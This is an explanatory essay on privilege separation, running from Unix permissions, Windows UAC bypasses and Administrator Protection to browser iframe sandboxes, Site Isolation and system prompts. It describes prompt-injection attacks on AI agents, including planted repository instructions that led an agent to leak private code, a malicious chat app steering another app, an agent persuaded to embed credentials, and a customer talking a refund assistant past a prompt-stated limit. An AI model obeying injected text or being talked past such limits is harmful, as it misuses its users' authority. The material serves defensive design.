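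To address the same problem on the Mac, Apple has required apps since macOS 10.15 to get the user's consent before opening files in places such as Documents, Downloads and the Desktop, according to its *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. This would stop Nora's game from quietly reading her letters, but perhaps not her key, because the hidden folder where SSH normally keeps its keys is not among the protected locations listed in the Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025). Users can also give an app access to the whole disk, and the article advises them to check periodically which apps still need it.

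Landlock, another Linux feature, lets a program restrict itself without root privileges. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process lists the files and network ports it will need and asks the kernel to deny it access to any others. The process can add restrictions later but can never remove any, and they apply to every program it starts. A Trojan horse won't restrict itself, but a launcher can restrict itself first and then start the untrusted program. Older kernels support fewer restrictions, and Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever are available, so the same program may be less confined on an older kernel.

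### Agents that run as their user

Many AI agents run on a personal computer under the user's own account, as Nora's game did. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that whatever the model outputs runs with all of that user's authority, whether it follows the user's request or text from a downloaded file. They compared agents with a list of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a close equivalent in agents, and 65, including the separation of privileges, had none. Their title exaggerates somewhat, since ring 0 is the processor mode reserved for the kernel, and an agent running as Nora still can't read Tom's files. But it can read her key, and on a Mac an agent she starts from the Terminal app also gets the folder access she has given Terminal.

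An agent can be dangerous even if its author isn't hostile. If a prompt injection in a web page or an email succeeds, the agent becomes a confused deputy, using its owner's authority to carry out a stranger's instructions. Misusing Tymshare's compiler required giving it the name of one particular file, whereas an agent can be given a whole task.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four personal assistants of the kind OpenClaw made popular. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input and enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed that input, whereas an operating system separates enforcement from processing.

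The user's authority also extends to online accounts. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, for which it needs two read-only tools. If he has connected it with a common type of access token, it has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository he can reach. An attacker reportedly exploited this kind of access by placing an instruction in a public repository, which led an agent to publish its user's private repositories.

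A token limited to reading that one repository would have prevented the leak. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a bug, which requires writing code.

Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that every agent should have its own identity and a specific set of permissions. On a Unix machine, the nine permission bits are enough to keep Nora's key from an agent that has its own account. Deciding what else the account should be able to reach is harder. An Android app does a fixed set of things, and its developer chooses the permissions it requests. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no developer choosing its permissions, and that its task is given in ordinary language and may change from minute to minute. A person or program has to work out the permissions from the task, often after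 the agent has read untrusted text.

Even a clear task may not settle what a program should be allowed to do. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It could process the records on its own machine or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but the second discloses the records to another company, and permission to read them does not imply permission to share them. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that Linux has users and processes but no built-in notion of "delegation for a specific goal".

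Researchers have proposed several ways to supply it. Parkinson and colleagues would start each agent with very little authority and let it borrow more for a limited time, at a price shown to the model when it chooses between plans. They present this as a design and leave open how well it would work. *AC4A* (2026) treats the agent as untrusted and checks its actions against permissions that the agent can't change without the user's approval. Such a check can keep an agent within its permissions but can't make it choose the right action, so an agent allowed to send email for Nora can still send the wrong message.

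## User Account Control in Windows

Nora's game could read her SSH key because it ran with her rights, but it couldn't change the operating system, which requires root access on Unix. Most Windows users in the mid-2000s lacked that protection. TechNet Magazine's *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control* reports that over 90 percent of them worked with administrative privileges. Any program they started could rewrite parts of Windows, turn off antivirus software or read other users' files.

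Windows already offered standard accounts, which have no administrator rights, but few people could work comfortably in one. According to Microsoft's *Why User Account Control?*, developers kept writing programs that required administrator rights, so many companies made their employees administrators. The design of Windows also contributed to the problem. Mark Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* (2007) that Windows XP let only administrators change the computer's clock, because security protocols depend on it, and treated a change of time zone as a change to the clock. Some companies had to keep their travelling staff as administrators for that reason alone.

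Russinovich, a senior engineer at Microsoft, was describing the thinking behind User Account Control (UAC), which the company introduced in Windows Vista, on general sale from January 2007. Vista let standard users change the time zone, set up wireless connections and install critical updates. When an old program tried to save data in a system folder, Vista redirected the data to the user's private folder, and the program carried on as if it had succeeded. For people who still had administrator accounts, Vista added a prompt.

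### One account with two identities

When an administrator logs on, UAC creates two access tokens, records the kernel checks to see what a process may do. One carries full administrator rights and the other only those of a standard user. Programs normally start with the limited token. If a program needs administrator rights, Windows dims the screen and asks the user to continue or cancel. Microsoft calls granting these rights "elevation". A standard user sees a similar prompt but has to enter an administrator's password.

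Windows shows the prompt on a separate desktop that the user's own programs can't reach, so malware can't change its wording. Windows also assigns every process an integrity level. A process at the ordinary level can't write to an elevated process, read its memory or send clicks and keystrokes to its windows. The kernel and the windowing system enforce these rules, so a limited program can't change them.

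But both tokens belong to the same account, so limited and elevated programs share one profile, the folders and settings that Windows keeps for each user. Suppose Nora runs the game from an administrator account on a Vista laptop. Windows stops the game from changing system files, but the game can change Nora's own settings, as any program she runs can. Later she opens a genuine system tool and approves its prompt, which gives the tool full rights. The tool may then read settings that the game has changed.

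The prompt doesn't help Nora here. Russinovich points out that it identifies only the program about to start, not what the program will do or which files and extensions it will load. Anderson's reference monitor had to check every request, but UAC prompts the user once, when the elevated program starts, and leaves the shared settings accessible to both elevated and unelevated programs.

### A convenience with no promise behind it

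Microsoft knew about this weakness and had accepted it. In February 2007, Microsoft's Russinovich explained in a blog post, *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries*, that UAC, unlike the separation between two users, did not define a security boundary. Vista left some openings for convenience and for compatibility with old programs. For instance, elevated programs ran in the user's own account, which gave them access to the user's files and settings, as people usually want. In his June article, he called elevations "conveniences and not security boundaries".

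In the February post, he concluded that because UAC defined no boundary, possible attacks on it, "regardless of ease or scope, are not security bugs."

He had earlier recommended a cruder version of the same arrangement to Windows XP users, although he knew of several ways to escape it. So few people used it that malware authors hadn't bothered to write code that did so. He recognised that Vista would change this by putting an improved version on every computer that ran it.

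Russinovich said Microsoft added the prompt because it wanted everyone to run as a standard user by default, and developers to write all software on that assumption. He thought that without an easy way to elevate, most people would keep using administrator rights all the time. Anyone who wanted a security guarantee could do daily work in a standard account and switch to a separate administrator account when necessary.

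### Windows 7 and silent elevation

Windows 7, released in 2009, let selected Microsoft programs elevate without a prompt so that people changing system settings would be interrupted less. Users could bring the prompts back, but few changed the default.

The exemption applied to particular programs, which other software could sometimes misuse to gain administrator rights. In February 2009, months before the release, *Windows 7 UAC whitelist* demonstrated a program that put a file in a protected folder without the user's consent. In *Evolving the Windows User Model*, spoofy (2025), a member of Microsoft's security review team, wrote that silent elevation had "introduced a huge hole" in the Windows security model.

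Silent elevation made more sense if the prompt was meant to change how other companies wrote software. Their programs still triggered prompts, so their developers still had a reason to stop requiring administrator rights. But UAC was now a weaker barrier to malware than it had been in Vista.

A UAC bypass lets a limited program gain administrator rights without the user's agreement. James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's security research team, wrote in January 2026 that a public catalogue listed 81 bypass techniques. That total includes some that major Windows updates have blocked, although Microsoft never officially acknowledges fixing a UAC bypass. Others still work on the latest version of Windows 11, and malware regularly uses known ones.

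Because UAC counts only as defence in depth, Microsoft doesn't pay a bounty for reports of bypasses either. This policy affects which flaws people report to the company. Years before 2026, Forshaw noticed an oddity in Windows that might have let a program bypass UAC, though he couldn't find a practical way to use it. He didn't report it because he saw no point when UAC was not a security boundary.

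### Were users misled?

Critics mostly objected to how Microsoft had presented UAC. After a conversation with Russinovich, the blogger kurtsh (2007) wrote in *Mark's Advice to Windows Vista users on Security & Access Elevation* that the Windows team had grouped four separate features under one name to show how much effort had gone into protecting Vista from malware, and then "proceeded to market the hell out of it". The journalist Tim Anderson (2008), in *Why UAC is (mostly) not a security boundary*, thought Microsoft had explained the purpose of UAC poorly. He welcomed an article by Crispin Cowan, a security expert at the company, who wrote that its long-term value was in making it possible for everyone to run as a standard user.

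*Windows 7 UAC whitelist* quotes another blogger, who asked why UAC's icon was a shield if Microsoft hadn't designed UAC to protect anyone. The question is fair, because Russinovich published his explanation on a technical blog and in a magazine for IT professionals, while ordinary users saw the shield in Windows itself, on buttons and menu items that led to a prompt. They had little reason to suspect that Microsoft didn't guarantee the protection the shield implied.

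Microsoft's advice to use a standard account also drew criticism. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* (2009), Russinovich again recommended such accounts, which prevent the user's programs from tampering with the antivirus software and firewall. *Windows 7 UAC whitelist* called standard accounts "a distraction and an excuse" and argued that the case for them would hold only once Windows made them the default and pleasant enough for people to tolerate.

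The evidence that UAC changed software is mixed. According to spoofy, Microsoft had removed so many unnecessary requests for administrator rights by 2025 that ending silent elevation would still leave far fewer prompts than in Vista. But spoofy concedes in the same post that UAC had not fully lived up to expectations, and Microsoft was still advising developers that year not to elevate a whole program for a single task.

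Microsoft had a good reason to ship the prompt, since most programs now run with limited rights even when an administrator starts them. But Microsoft could have achieved this without letting people think the prompt would stop malware. The critics were right about how the company presented the prompt, and Microsoft could have corrected that without changing any code.

### Administrator Protection

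Microsoft eventually tried to build the security boundary that many people had assumed User Account Control provided. Administrator Protection, a feature of Windows 11, gives each administrator a second, hidden account that Windows manages. The hidden account has no password, and only certain system processes can log on to it. It has its own profile, so a program with limited rights can no longer plant settings for an elevated program to read.

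When Nora approves a prompt under this system, Windows logs on to the hidden account and creates a token for that one program. It destroys the token when the program ends. Windows also stops nearly all silent elevation, and it can ask Nora for her face, fingerprint or PIN instead of a click.

In May 2025, Microsoft told developers in *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* that administrator protection's separate profile made elevation a security boundary. Earlier that year, spoofy had reported a test of 79 known UAC bypasses, in which administrator protection fully or partly blocked all but one. Ending silent elevation had put 23 programs and about 92 programming interfaces out of attackers' reach.

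An attacker can still try to fool the user. In his review, Forshaw assumed that a method which shows the user a prompt doesn't break the boundary, and he expects malware to keep gaining administrator rights by getting people to accept. The prompt still names a program but doesn't show everything the program will load, which spoofy acknowledges as a remaining weakness.

### Forshaw's nine findings

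Forshaw usually avoids studying features before their release, because the flaws he finds may be in temporary code. Microsoft asked him to look at this one anyway, gave him a design document and assured him that it would fix what he found.

Forshaw found nine ways to gain full administrator rights without a prompt. Microsoft fixed all of them, some before it released the feature in an optional update in October 2025 and others in later security bulletins. Several were old, publicly documented UAC bypasses. One belonged to a class that spoofy had described as blocked, but it still worked in the preview version Forshaw tested.

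In a second article for Project Zero, in February 2026, Forshaw traced five of the nine to an exception Microsoft had made for disabled users. A screen reader must be able to read an elevated program's windows and press its buttons, which integrity levels would normally prevent. Vista therefore exempted approved accessibility programs from this restriction. It also started them without a prompt, because some people can't answer a prompt until their accessibility software is running. Administrator Protection kept the exception, so these programs had high integrity but still used the limited user's profile. Microsoft has since moved them to a restricted version of the hidden account's identity.

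Another finding came from the oddity that Forshaw had decided not to report years earlier. He had never managed to exploit it under UAC, but Administrator Protection changed how Windows creates the elevated identity, which made an attack practical. The flaw depended on five Windows behaviours, one of them a recent security measure, and Forshaw didn't blame Microsoft's testers for missing it.

Forshaw thought more rigorous testing would have caught many of the known bypasses. He also thought Microsoft should have been bolder. The company adjusted UAC instead of replacing it, so it carried over almost twenty years of unfixed bypasses, each of which became a vulnerability once Microsoft promised a security boundary. Forshaw would have preferred a system that grants a user specific extra powers for specific tasks, as Linux can, but he suspected that compatibility with existing programs ruled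 this out.

### What the separation breaks

The shared profile was a weakness, but people had come to rely on it. With Administrator Protection on, a file Nora saves from an elevated program goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder, where she won't find it in the usual way. If she switches Notepad to its dark theme, the elevated Notepad stays light. Extensions she has installed for Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming tool, are missing when she runs it elevated, and Microsoft doesn't support running it that way with the feature on. She may also see more prompts, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, as users of AI agents do.

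Microsoft disabled Administrator Protection on 1 December 2025, less than two months after its release. Forshaw attributed the suspension to an application compatibility problem that was probably unrelated to his findings. Microsoft called the problem a "reliability issue" and promised to bring the feature back.

Microsoft was also tightening UAC itself. It explains in a 2026 Tech Community article that these changes arrive through Windows updates whether or not Administrator Protection is on. Microsoft's *Hardening administrative actions* (2026) warns that sign-ins may fail on computers that a company has cloned without first running the proper preparation tool. Microsoft describes this as "by design" and recommends rebuilding the affected machines.

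### Its status in late 2026

Administrator Protection returned in an optional update on 27 August 2026, and Pureinfotech's *KB5124008 (build 26200.9445) for Windows 11 drops* (2026) reports that the regular September update also included it. In May 2025 Microsoft hoped to turn it on by default "very soon", but it is currently off by default. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) reports that it doesn't yet cover Windows servers or Microsoft's cloud PCs.

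Microsoft has also stopped describing Administrator Protection as a security boundary. It had earlier announced a new security boundary "with our support to fix any reported security bugs", in text reproduced in the tutorial *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*. Microsoft's August release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), describe the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary". The notes give no reason for the change. The servicing criteria count only the boundaries they name, and they don't mention Administrator Protection.

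Microsoft's practice has been better than this wording suggests. It fixed Forshaw's nine findings, and in June 2026 it fixed another bypass with its own entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates that flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. UAC bypasses have rarely had such treatment. But Microsoft has published no commitment to patch the next bypass, so a company that turns the feature on today has only this record to go by.

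Forshaw judged Administrator Protection an improvement on UAC, assuming Microsoft would enable it by default. For the greatest safety, he advised doing everyday work in a non-administrator account, as Russinovich had advised in 2007. Microsoft now recommends this for the cloud PCs that Administrator Protection doesn't cover.

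## Embedded frames and the sandbox attribute in web browsers

A standard account stops Nora's programs from changing Windows, but it can't separate her bank's website from a game site open in the next tab. Her browser runs code from both sites under her user ID, so the browser has to keep them apart, which is hardest when one page contains another.

A frame is a rectangle in a web page that displays a second page. Netscape introduced frames with Navigator 2.0 in the mid-1990s, and Microsoft soon added the more flexible inline frame, or iframe, in Internet Explorer 3.0. *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) describes a frame as a way for a page's author to delegate part of the screen to another document. Frames were a layout feature, useful for showing another company's map or advertisement, and they did not restrict what the framed page could do.

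The sandbox attribute came much later, with HTML5, and its designers did intend it as a restriction. Developers add it to an iframe to limit what the framed page can do. An iframe without it relies on the same-origin policy, a general browser rule, for its protection, though it looks just as isolated.

### The same-origin policy

An origin is the combination of an address's scheme, host and port. In https://mail.example.com/inbox, the scheme is https, the host is mail.example.com, and the port is 443, the default for https. The page https://mail.example.com/sent has the same origin, because the rest of the address doesn't count. The origin is different for http://mail.example.com/inbox (different scheme), https://files.example.com/inbox (different host) and https://mail.example.com:8443/inbox (different port).

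A page can include scripts, which are programs the browser runs. Under the same-origin policy, a script in one frame can read or change the contents of another only if both frames have the same origin. If Nora's mail page shows an advertisement in a frame from another company's server, the advertisement's scripts can't read her mail. Zalewski (2008), in *Browser Security Handbook, part 2*, calls the policy "perhaps the most important security concept within modern browsers", and Microsoft lists it as a Windows security boundary.

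A script gets the origin of the page that includes it, so a script that a mail company loads directly into its own page can read the page's contents. Barth and colleagues give the example of Yelp, a review site that wanted to place restaurant markers on a Google map. Yelp had to use the script version of the map, which meant Google could alter Yelp's reviews and take its customers' data. A framed map would have been safer, but in 2008 frames from different origins had no fully secure way to exchange messages.

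### Redirecting someone else's frame

The same-origin policy covered reading and changing a frame's contents. Browsers had a separate rule for navigation, or sending a frame to a new address. Before 1999, all browsers let any frame navigate any other.

That year, Georgi Guninski noticed that Citibank's login page kept its password field in a frame. A hostile page in another window could replace that frame with an identical-looking one that sent the password to an attacker. The browser would still show the bank's address and the lock icon. The attack didn't need to read the bank's page, so it didn't violate the same-origin policy.

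In 2001, Mozilla limited each frame to navigating frames in its own window. Barth and colleagues point out that this rule depended on honest sites never embedding dishonest ones. By 2008, sites such as iGoogle were showing small programs from many companies side by side, and a malicious program could replace another on the same page.

Barth and colleagues preferred the rule in Internet Explorer 7, which let a frame navigate only the frames nested inside it. A page can already draw over those frames, so navigating them gives it little new power to deceive. Microsoft had wanted an even stricter rule for Internet Explorer 6 but kept the permissive one as the default because the stricter one would have broken too many websites. Attackers could still bypass the Internet Explorer 7 rule through the Flash plug-in.

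Apple adopted the version 7 rule in a security update in December 2007, and Mozilla adopted it for Firefox 3, according to Stanford's *Protecting Browsers from Frame Hijacking Attacks*. Frames had started as a layout feature, but browser makers were now fixing failures in their isolation as security flaws.

Web developers had meanwhile improvised a way for frames to communicate. One frame could change the end of another frame's address without reloading it, and the second frame could read the change as a message. Only the intended frame could read the message, but it couldn't identify the sender. Microsoft and IBM had each built a protocol on top of this method to solve this. Barth and colleagues found that an attacker could impersonate the sender in both protocols, and the companies fixed them.

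Browser makers were also introducing postMessage, a function for communication between frames. It identified the sender reliably, but an attacker who navigated the receiving frame at the right moment would get the message. Barth and colleagues proposed letting the sender specify the recipient's origin, so the browser delivers the message only if the frame still has that origin. The HTML5 working group accepted the change, and AI products now use postMessage to communicate with the pages they frame.

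### What the sandbox attribute removes

Unlike the same-origin policy, the sandbox attribute can stop a framed page from running scripts, opening windows or displaying a deceptive form. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML Standard that browser makers follow, defines the attribute's effects.

If the sandbox attribute is empty, the browser disables scripts, forms, plug-ins and pop-up windows in the framed page and stops the page's links from opening in other frames. It also gives the page a unique origin, so it treats the page as foreign even to the server it came from. WHATWG suggests displaying blog comments this way as an extra layer of protection, in case someone gets a script into a comment.

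The author can restore individual abilities by listing permissions in the attribute. These are the main ones:

| Permission | What the framed page can do again |
|---|---|
| allow-scripts | Run scripts |
| allow-same-origin | Use its real origin, including that origin's cookies and stored data |
| allow-forms | Submit forms |
| allow-popups | Open new windows, which stay sandboxed unless the author adds a further permission |
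| allow-top-navigation | Send the whole tab to another address |
| allow-downloads | Download files |

The name "allow-same-origin" is easy to misread. The keyword lets a framed page keep its own origin, but doesn't give it the origin of the page around it. In WHATWG's example, a page embeds a map from another site and allows it scripts, forms and its own origin. The map can communicate with its own server, but the same-origin policy still stops it from accessing the surrounding page, and the sandbox still blocks plug-ins and pop-ups.

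Letting a framed page both run scripts and keep its real origin is dangerous when the surrounding page has the same origin. The same-origin policy then lets the framed page's scripts change the surrounding page, including the sandbox attribute itself. WHATWG warns that the framed page can remove the attribute and then reload itself, "effectively breaking out of the sandbox altogether". The reload is necessary because the browser applies the restrictions when it loads a page. Neither permission is enough alone, since the page needs scripts to make the change and its real origin to reach the attribute. Granting both in this case breaks Anderson's rule that the confined party must not be able to tamper with the check.

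A sandbox attribute applies only to the frame it is attached to. Suppose Nora's mail company shows attachments in sandboxed frames but stores them at mail.example.com. If an attacker sends her a direct link to a malicious attachment and she clicks it, her browser opens the attachment in an ordinary tab, without the sandbox, and its scripts run with the same origin as her mail.

WHATWG therefore advises websites to keep potentially hostile files on a separate domain. If the company stores attachments at example.net, a malicious one can't read her mail even if she opens it directly. W3C's *The iframe element* (2011), an early draft of HTML5, included both warnings but recommended labelling hostile files with a special file type instead of moving them to another domain.

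### Site Isolation

Until 2018, the code that enforced the same-origin policy mostly ran in the same processes as the pages it was meant to restrain. Browsers such as Chrome already displayed pages and ran their scripts in renderer processes with few operating-system privileges, which made it harder for a malicious page to install malware. But one renderer could hold several sites, so a user's mail and a framed advertisement might share a process and its memory.

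*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) explains that most rendering engines predate multi-process browsers. To draw a page or search its text, these engines relied on having all the page's frames in one process. Moving some frames to another process therefore required changes throughout the browser.

Because sites shared a renderer process, an attacker who exploited a bug in the renderer could read any site's data in that process and impersonate another site when requesting data from the rest of the browser. Reis and colleagues counted 94 bugs reported in Chrome between 2014 and 2018 that let one origin read another's pages.

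Spectre, an attack made public in 2018, did not require a bug in the browser. Processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. They discard the results of a wrong prediction, but running the instructions leaves traces that a program can detect by measuring how long memory takes to respond. Researchers showed that a web page's script could use these traces to read other data in the same browser process, including data that the same-origin policy was supposed to protect.

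Browser makers first responded by giving scripts less precise clocks and by changing how browsers compile scripts. Reis and colleagues thought neither approach was adequate. Scripts can build their own clocks in many ways, and some of the compiler changes slowed certain work by up to 15%.

Google had already been developing Site Isolation as a defence against renderer bugs. It restricts each renderer to a single site, so a page and a frame from another site run in different processes. A more privileged browser process decides which site's data each renderer may receive, and the operating system stops the processes from accessing one another's memory. Google turned it on for desktop users in Chrome 67, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

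The change took almost 450,000 lines of code, but its effect on performance was smaller than one might expect. Reis and colleagues measured it on Windows computers in October 2018. The median number of renderer processes rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but total memory use rose by only 9–13% because each process was smaller. Pages took at most 2.25% longer to first show any content. Going back or forward to a recent page slowed more noticeably, from 177 to 227 milliseconds for the faster loads.

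In the six months after the launch, Google received two reports of ways around the same-origin policy, compared with nine in the six months before. Site Isolation blocked both. Reis and colleagues expected attackers to turn to other targets, such as images and videos from other sites, which Chrome still allowed into a page's process.

Site Isolation also separates pages by site, a coarser unit than the origin used in the same-origin policy. For example, mail.example.com and files.example.com have different origins but belong to the same site, example.com, so their pages can share a process. Google isolated sites rather than origins because some pages change their origin while running, and separating every origin could have disrupted up to 13.4% of page loads. Because a subdomain might not get its own process, websites have another reason to keep hostile files on a separate domain.

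The sandbox attribute benefited less because, in 2019, Chrome still enforced many of the attribute's restrictions inside the renderer, such as those on opening windows and navigating other frames. An attacker who had taken over the renderer could therefore ignore them.

Mozilla began rolling out its own Site Isolation in Firefox in 2021. Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze, quoted in The Hacker News (2021), considered separate operating-system processes the only way to provide the memory protection that Spectre made necessary. On Android, Chrome 77 had applied Site Isolation only to sites that users log into.

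### Framed pages in AI products

AI assistants increasingly show interactive pages inside a conversation. Outside developers write some of these pages and the model writes others, so the company running the assistant can't assume the code is safe. ChatGPT and Claude both put these pages in sandboxed frames.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT apps in October 2025. An app can include a widget, such as a map or a booking form, that appears in the conversation. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Security & Privacy*, the widget runs in an isolated frame with a strict content security policy that lists the addresses the widget may contact. The widget can't use the clipboard or open the browser's standard dialog boxes. If a developer gets permission to embed another page inside the widget, this list doesn't restrict the embedded page's own network requests. OpenAI tells developers to include the embedded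 page in their security review.

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes other risks that the frame does not remove. A misleading widget could persuade a user to do something unsafe. Data that reaches the developer's server is outside OpenAI's control, so OpenAI advises companies to treat it as shared externally. A widget can also send the model messages that don't appear in the visible conversation. OpenAI treats these as untrusted and requires the user's confirmation for consequential actions. If an app turns out to be malicious, OpenAI can disable it immediately.

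The same-origin policy has no equivalent inside the model's input. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) found that connected apps share one conversation even though their frames have separate origins, so a malicious app can add text that changes how the model uses another app. The paper attributes this to the design, since the shared conversation also lets the model combine several apps in one task.

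Other assistants use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), to connect to outside tools. MCP Apps, an extension proposed in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), lets those tools supply interactive pages. According to the MCP documentation, these apps "can't access the parent page, steal cookies, or escape their container." By default, they can't connect to outside servers either (Model Context Protocol, *MCP Apps Overview*). A developer can declare domains that an app needs, but data can leak even through an approved domain, as InfoQ (2026) reports of an Anthropic product.

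The promise that an app can't escape its frame holds only if the assistant's makers set up the frame correctly. A2UI, a project for displaying interfaces in AI applications, puts one frame inside another because an app can escape a single sandboxed frame that allows both scripts and same-origin status. Its guide says any frame with both permissions can be escaped, but WHATWG's warning is narrower and covers framed pages that share an origin with the page that embeds them.

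Even a perfectly isolated MCP app can affect what happens outside its frame. It can send requests to call tools, add messages to the conversation or change the information given to the model. The assistant's software can refuse these requests, so safety depends on which ones it allows as well as on the browser. The original proposal reflected this better than the later promise because it treated the sandboxed frame as one of several protections, along with advance review of an app's pages and a record of its messages.

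Anthropic's Claude can write web pages called artifacts, such as dashboards and games. In *How Anthropic built Artifacts*, Willison quotes the team's 2024 explanation that sandboxed frames with "full-site process isolation" protect the user's main Claude.ai session from malicious artifacts. Anthropic's setup instructions for government agencies list claudeusercontent.com as the source of artifact previews. Serving artifacts from a separate domain follows WHATWG's advice and lets a browser with Site Isolation put them in a different process from Claude.ai.

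The frame can't make an artifact's code safe to use elsewhere. Anthropic tells people who copy someone else's artifact into their own chat to treat it like a file from an unknown sender. Pasted code becomes part of the model's input, where the browser's rules don't apply.

The frame also doesn't check what the model puts in the page. According to Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can keep an artifact private, share it within their organisation or publish it. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports that nothing inspects the page between the model writing it and the system publishing it. In its test, Pluto Security persuaded an agent to include six made-up credentials in a part of the page that viewers don't see. If the credentials had been real, a user could have shared them without knowing they were in the page.

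## System prompts as rules for access

A browser records which server each page came from and uses that record to keep Nora's bank apart from a game site. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and a web page it has just fetched as one sequence of tokens, and only training leads it to follow some parts over others.

A shop might use the system prompt to give its assistant a name, a polite tone and a summary of the returns policy. Writing or changing a system prompt requires no code, so it is tempting to also include passwords, rules about what different users may do, and limits on the assistant's spending.

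### How the prompt reaches the model

When a customer types a question, the shop's software sends the model a transcript that starts with the system prompt and continues with the conversation so far, the results of any tool calls and the new message. The software marks where each part begins and ends and whether its role is system, user, assistant or tool. The markers are usually special tokens that a customer can't produce by typing. If he types a marker's characters, well-built software encodes them as ordinary text.

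A customer normally can't forge a role marker, but the marker doesn't itself restrict what the model does. The model turns the whole transcript, markers included, into numbers and computes the next token from all of them. A role marker is a label like the privilege bit in Saltzer and Schroeder's processor, but no hardware enforces it.

System prompts leak because they are part of the model's input, and a model can repeat or paraphrase anything in its input. A developer can instruct the model to keep the prompt confidential, but that instruction is just more text in the same input.

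### The order of priority

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, an order of priority that a model learns in training. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original order as system messages first, then the user's messages, then text returned by tools, which the model should treat as untrusted. OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. The system message now comes from the company that provides the model. A shop would put its assistant's instructions in the developer message, though many people still call them a system prompt.

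Guo and colleagues, who also work at OpenAI, define the order precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow, counting down from the highest priority. Then for each role in turn

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none is.

Suppose the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in French, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French and leave out the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both, and the model should ignore the request. Guo and colleagues explain that the model should ignore only the conflicting instructions, although the formula, read literally, would discard all of the user's instructions if any one of them conflicted with a higher-priority instruction.

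The formula describes how a model should respond. No component computes these sets while the model runs, and training only makes responses that fit them more likely.

It is also hard to say what counts as an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a company whose system prompt forbids sharing project details with outsiders. An outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. The question is information to report if the user has asked for a summary of new emails, but if the user has asked the model to answer them, it is a request to act on and conflicts with the company's rule. The email and its marker are identical in both cases. A programmer who sends a database its command and its data separately knows beforehand which is which, but here it depends on what the user wants.

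### A refund limit in two places

Suppose an online shop gives its assistant a tool for issuing refunds and writes in the system prompt, "Do not refund more than $100." Tom, who bought a coat for $450, tells the assistant that it arrived torn and that a manager has already approved a full refund. The model has to weigh Tom's story against the developer's instruction. If it accepts the story, it calls the refund tool with Tom's order number and the amount, and the payment service sends him $450.

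Suppose the shop instead puts the limit in the payment code, so the service rejects any amount over $100 before sending money. Tom can still talk the model into requesting $450, but the service receives only an order number and an amount, not his story, so it rejects the request however often he tries. With the limit in the prompt, every new conversation is another chance for the model to exceed it, so even a low failure rate adds up.

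Comparing the amount with the limit once isn't enough. Tom could ask for $90 five times, so the service should count earlier refunds on the same order. He could give Nora's order number, so the service should identify him from his login and not from the model. If the shop wants to allow exceptions, the manager's approval has to come through a channel Tom can't write to. A developer is likely to run into these questions when writing the limit in code, but putting it in the prompt leaves them to the model without anyone noticing.

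The code can't check whether the coat is torn either, so Tom may still get $100 he isn't owed, but the shop has capped its loss on that order. The shop should probably also keep the sentence in the prompt, so that the assistant can explain the policy and doesn't promise refunds that the payment service will reject.

### Secrets, roles and spending limits

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, covers this mistake in its top ten for language-model applications. According to the entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and developers should not use it as a security control.

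Its examples are hypothetical, but they show how the two errors differ. In one, a developer puts a tool's login details into the system prompt, and someone extracts the prompt and uses the details elsewhere. The leak itself causes the harm, and the remedy is to keep the login details in a system the model can't read.

In another example, a bank's chatbot has a system prompt that limits each user to $5,000 of transactions a day and $10,000 in loans. OWASP warns that attackers who learn these limits could get around them. Knowing a limit helps an attacker exceed it only if nothing stronger than the prompt enforces it. Otherwise, the bank might publish the same figures on its website without harm. Elsewhere in the entry, OWASP says the fundamental risk is leaving authorisation checks to the model, whether or not anyone reads the prompt. Likewise, if a prompt explains what the "admin" role may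 do and the model decides who counts as an admin, a user can try claiming to be one.

Hiding the system prompt better would not help much. OWASP points out that attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and seeing which requests it refuses.

OWASP says ordinary software should make decisions about privileges, because these decisions must be deterministic and auditable, and language models are not currently suited to that. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends splitting them among several agents and giving each only the access its task requires, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege.

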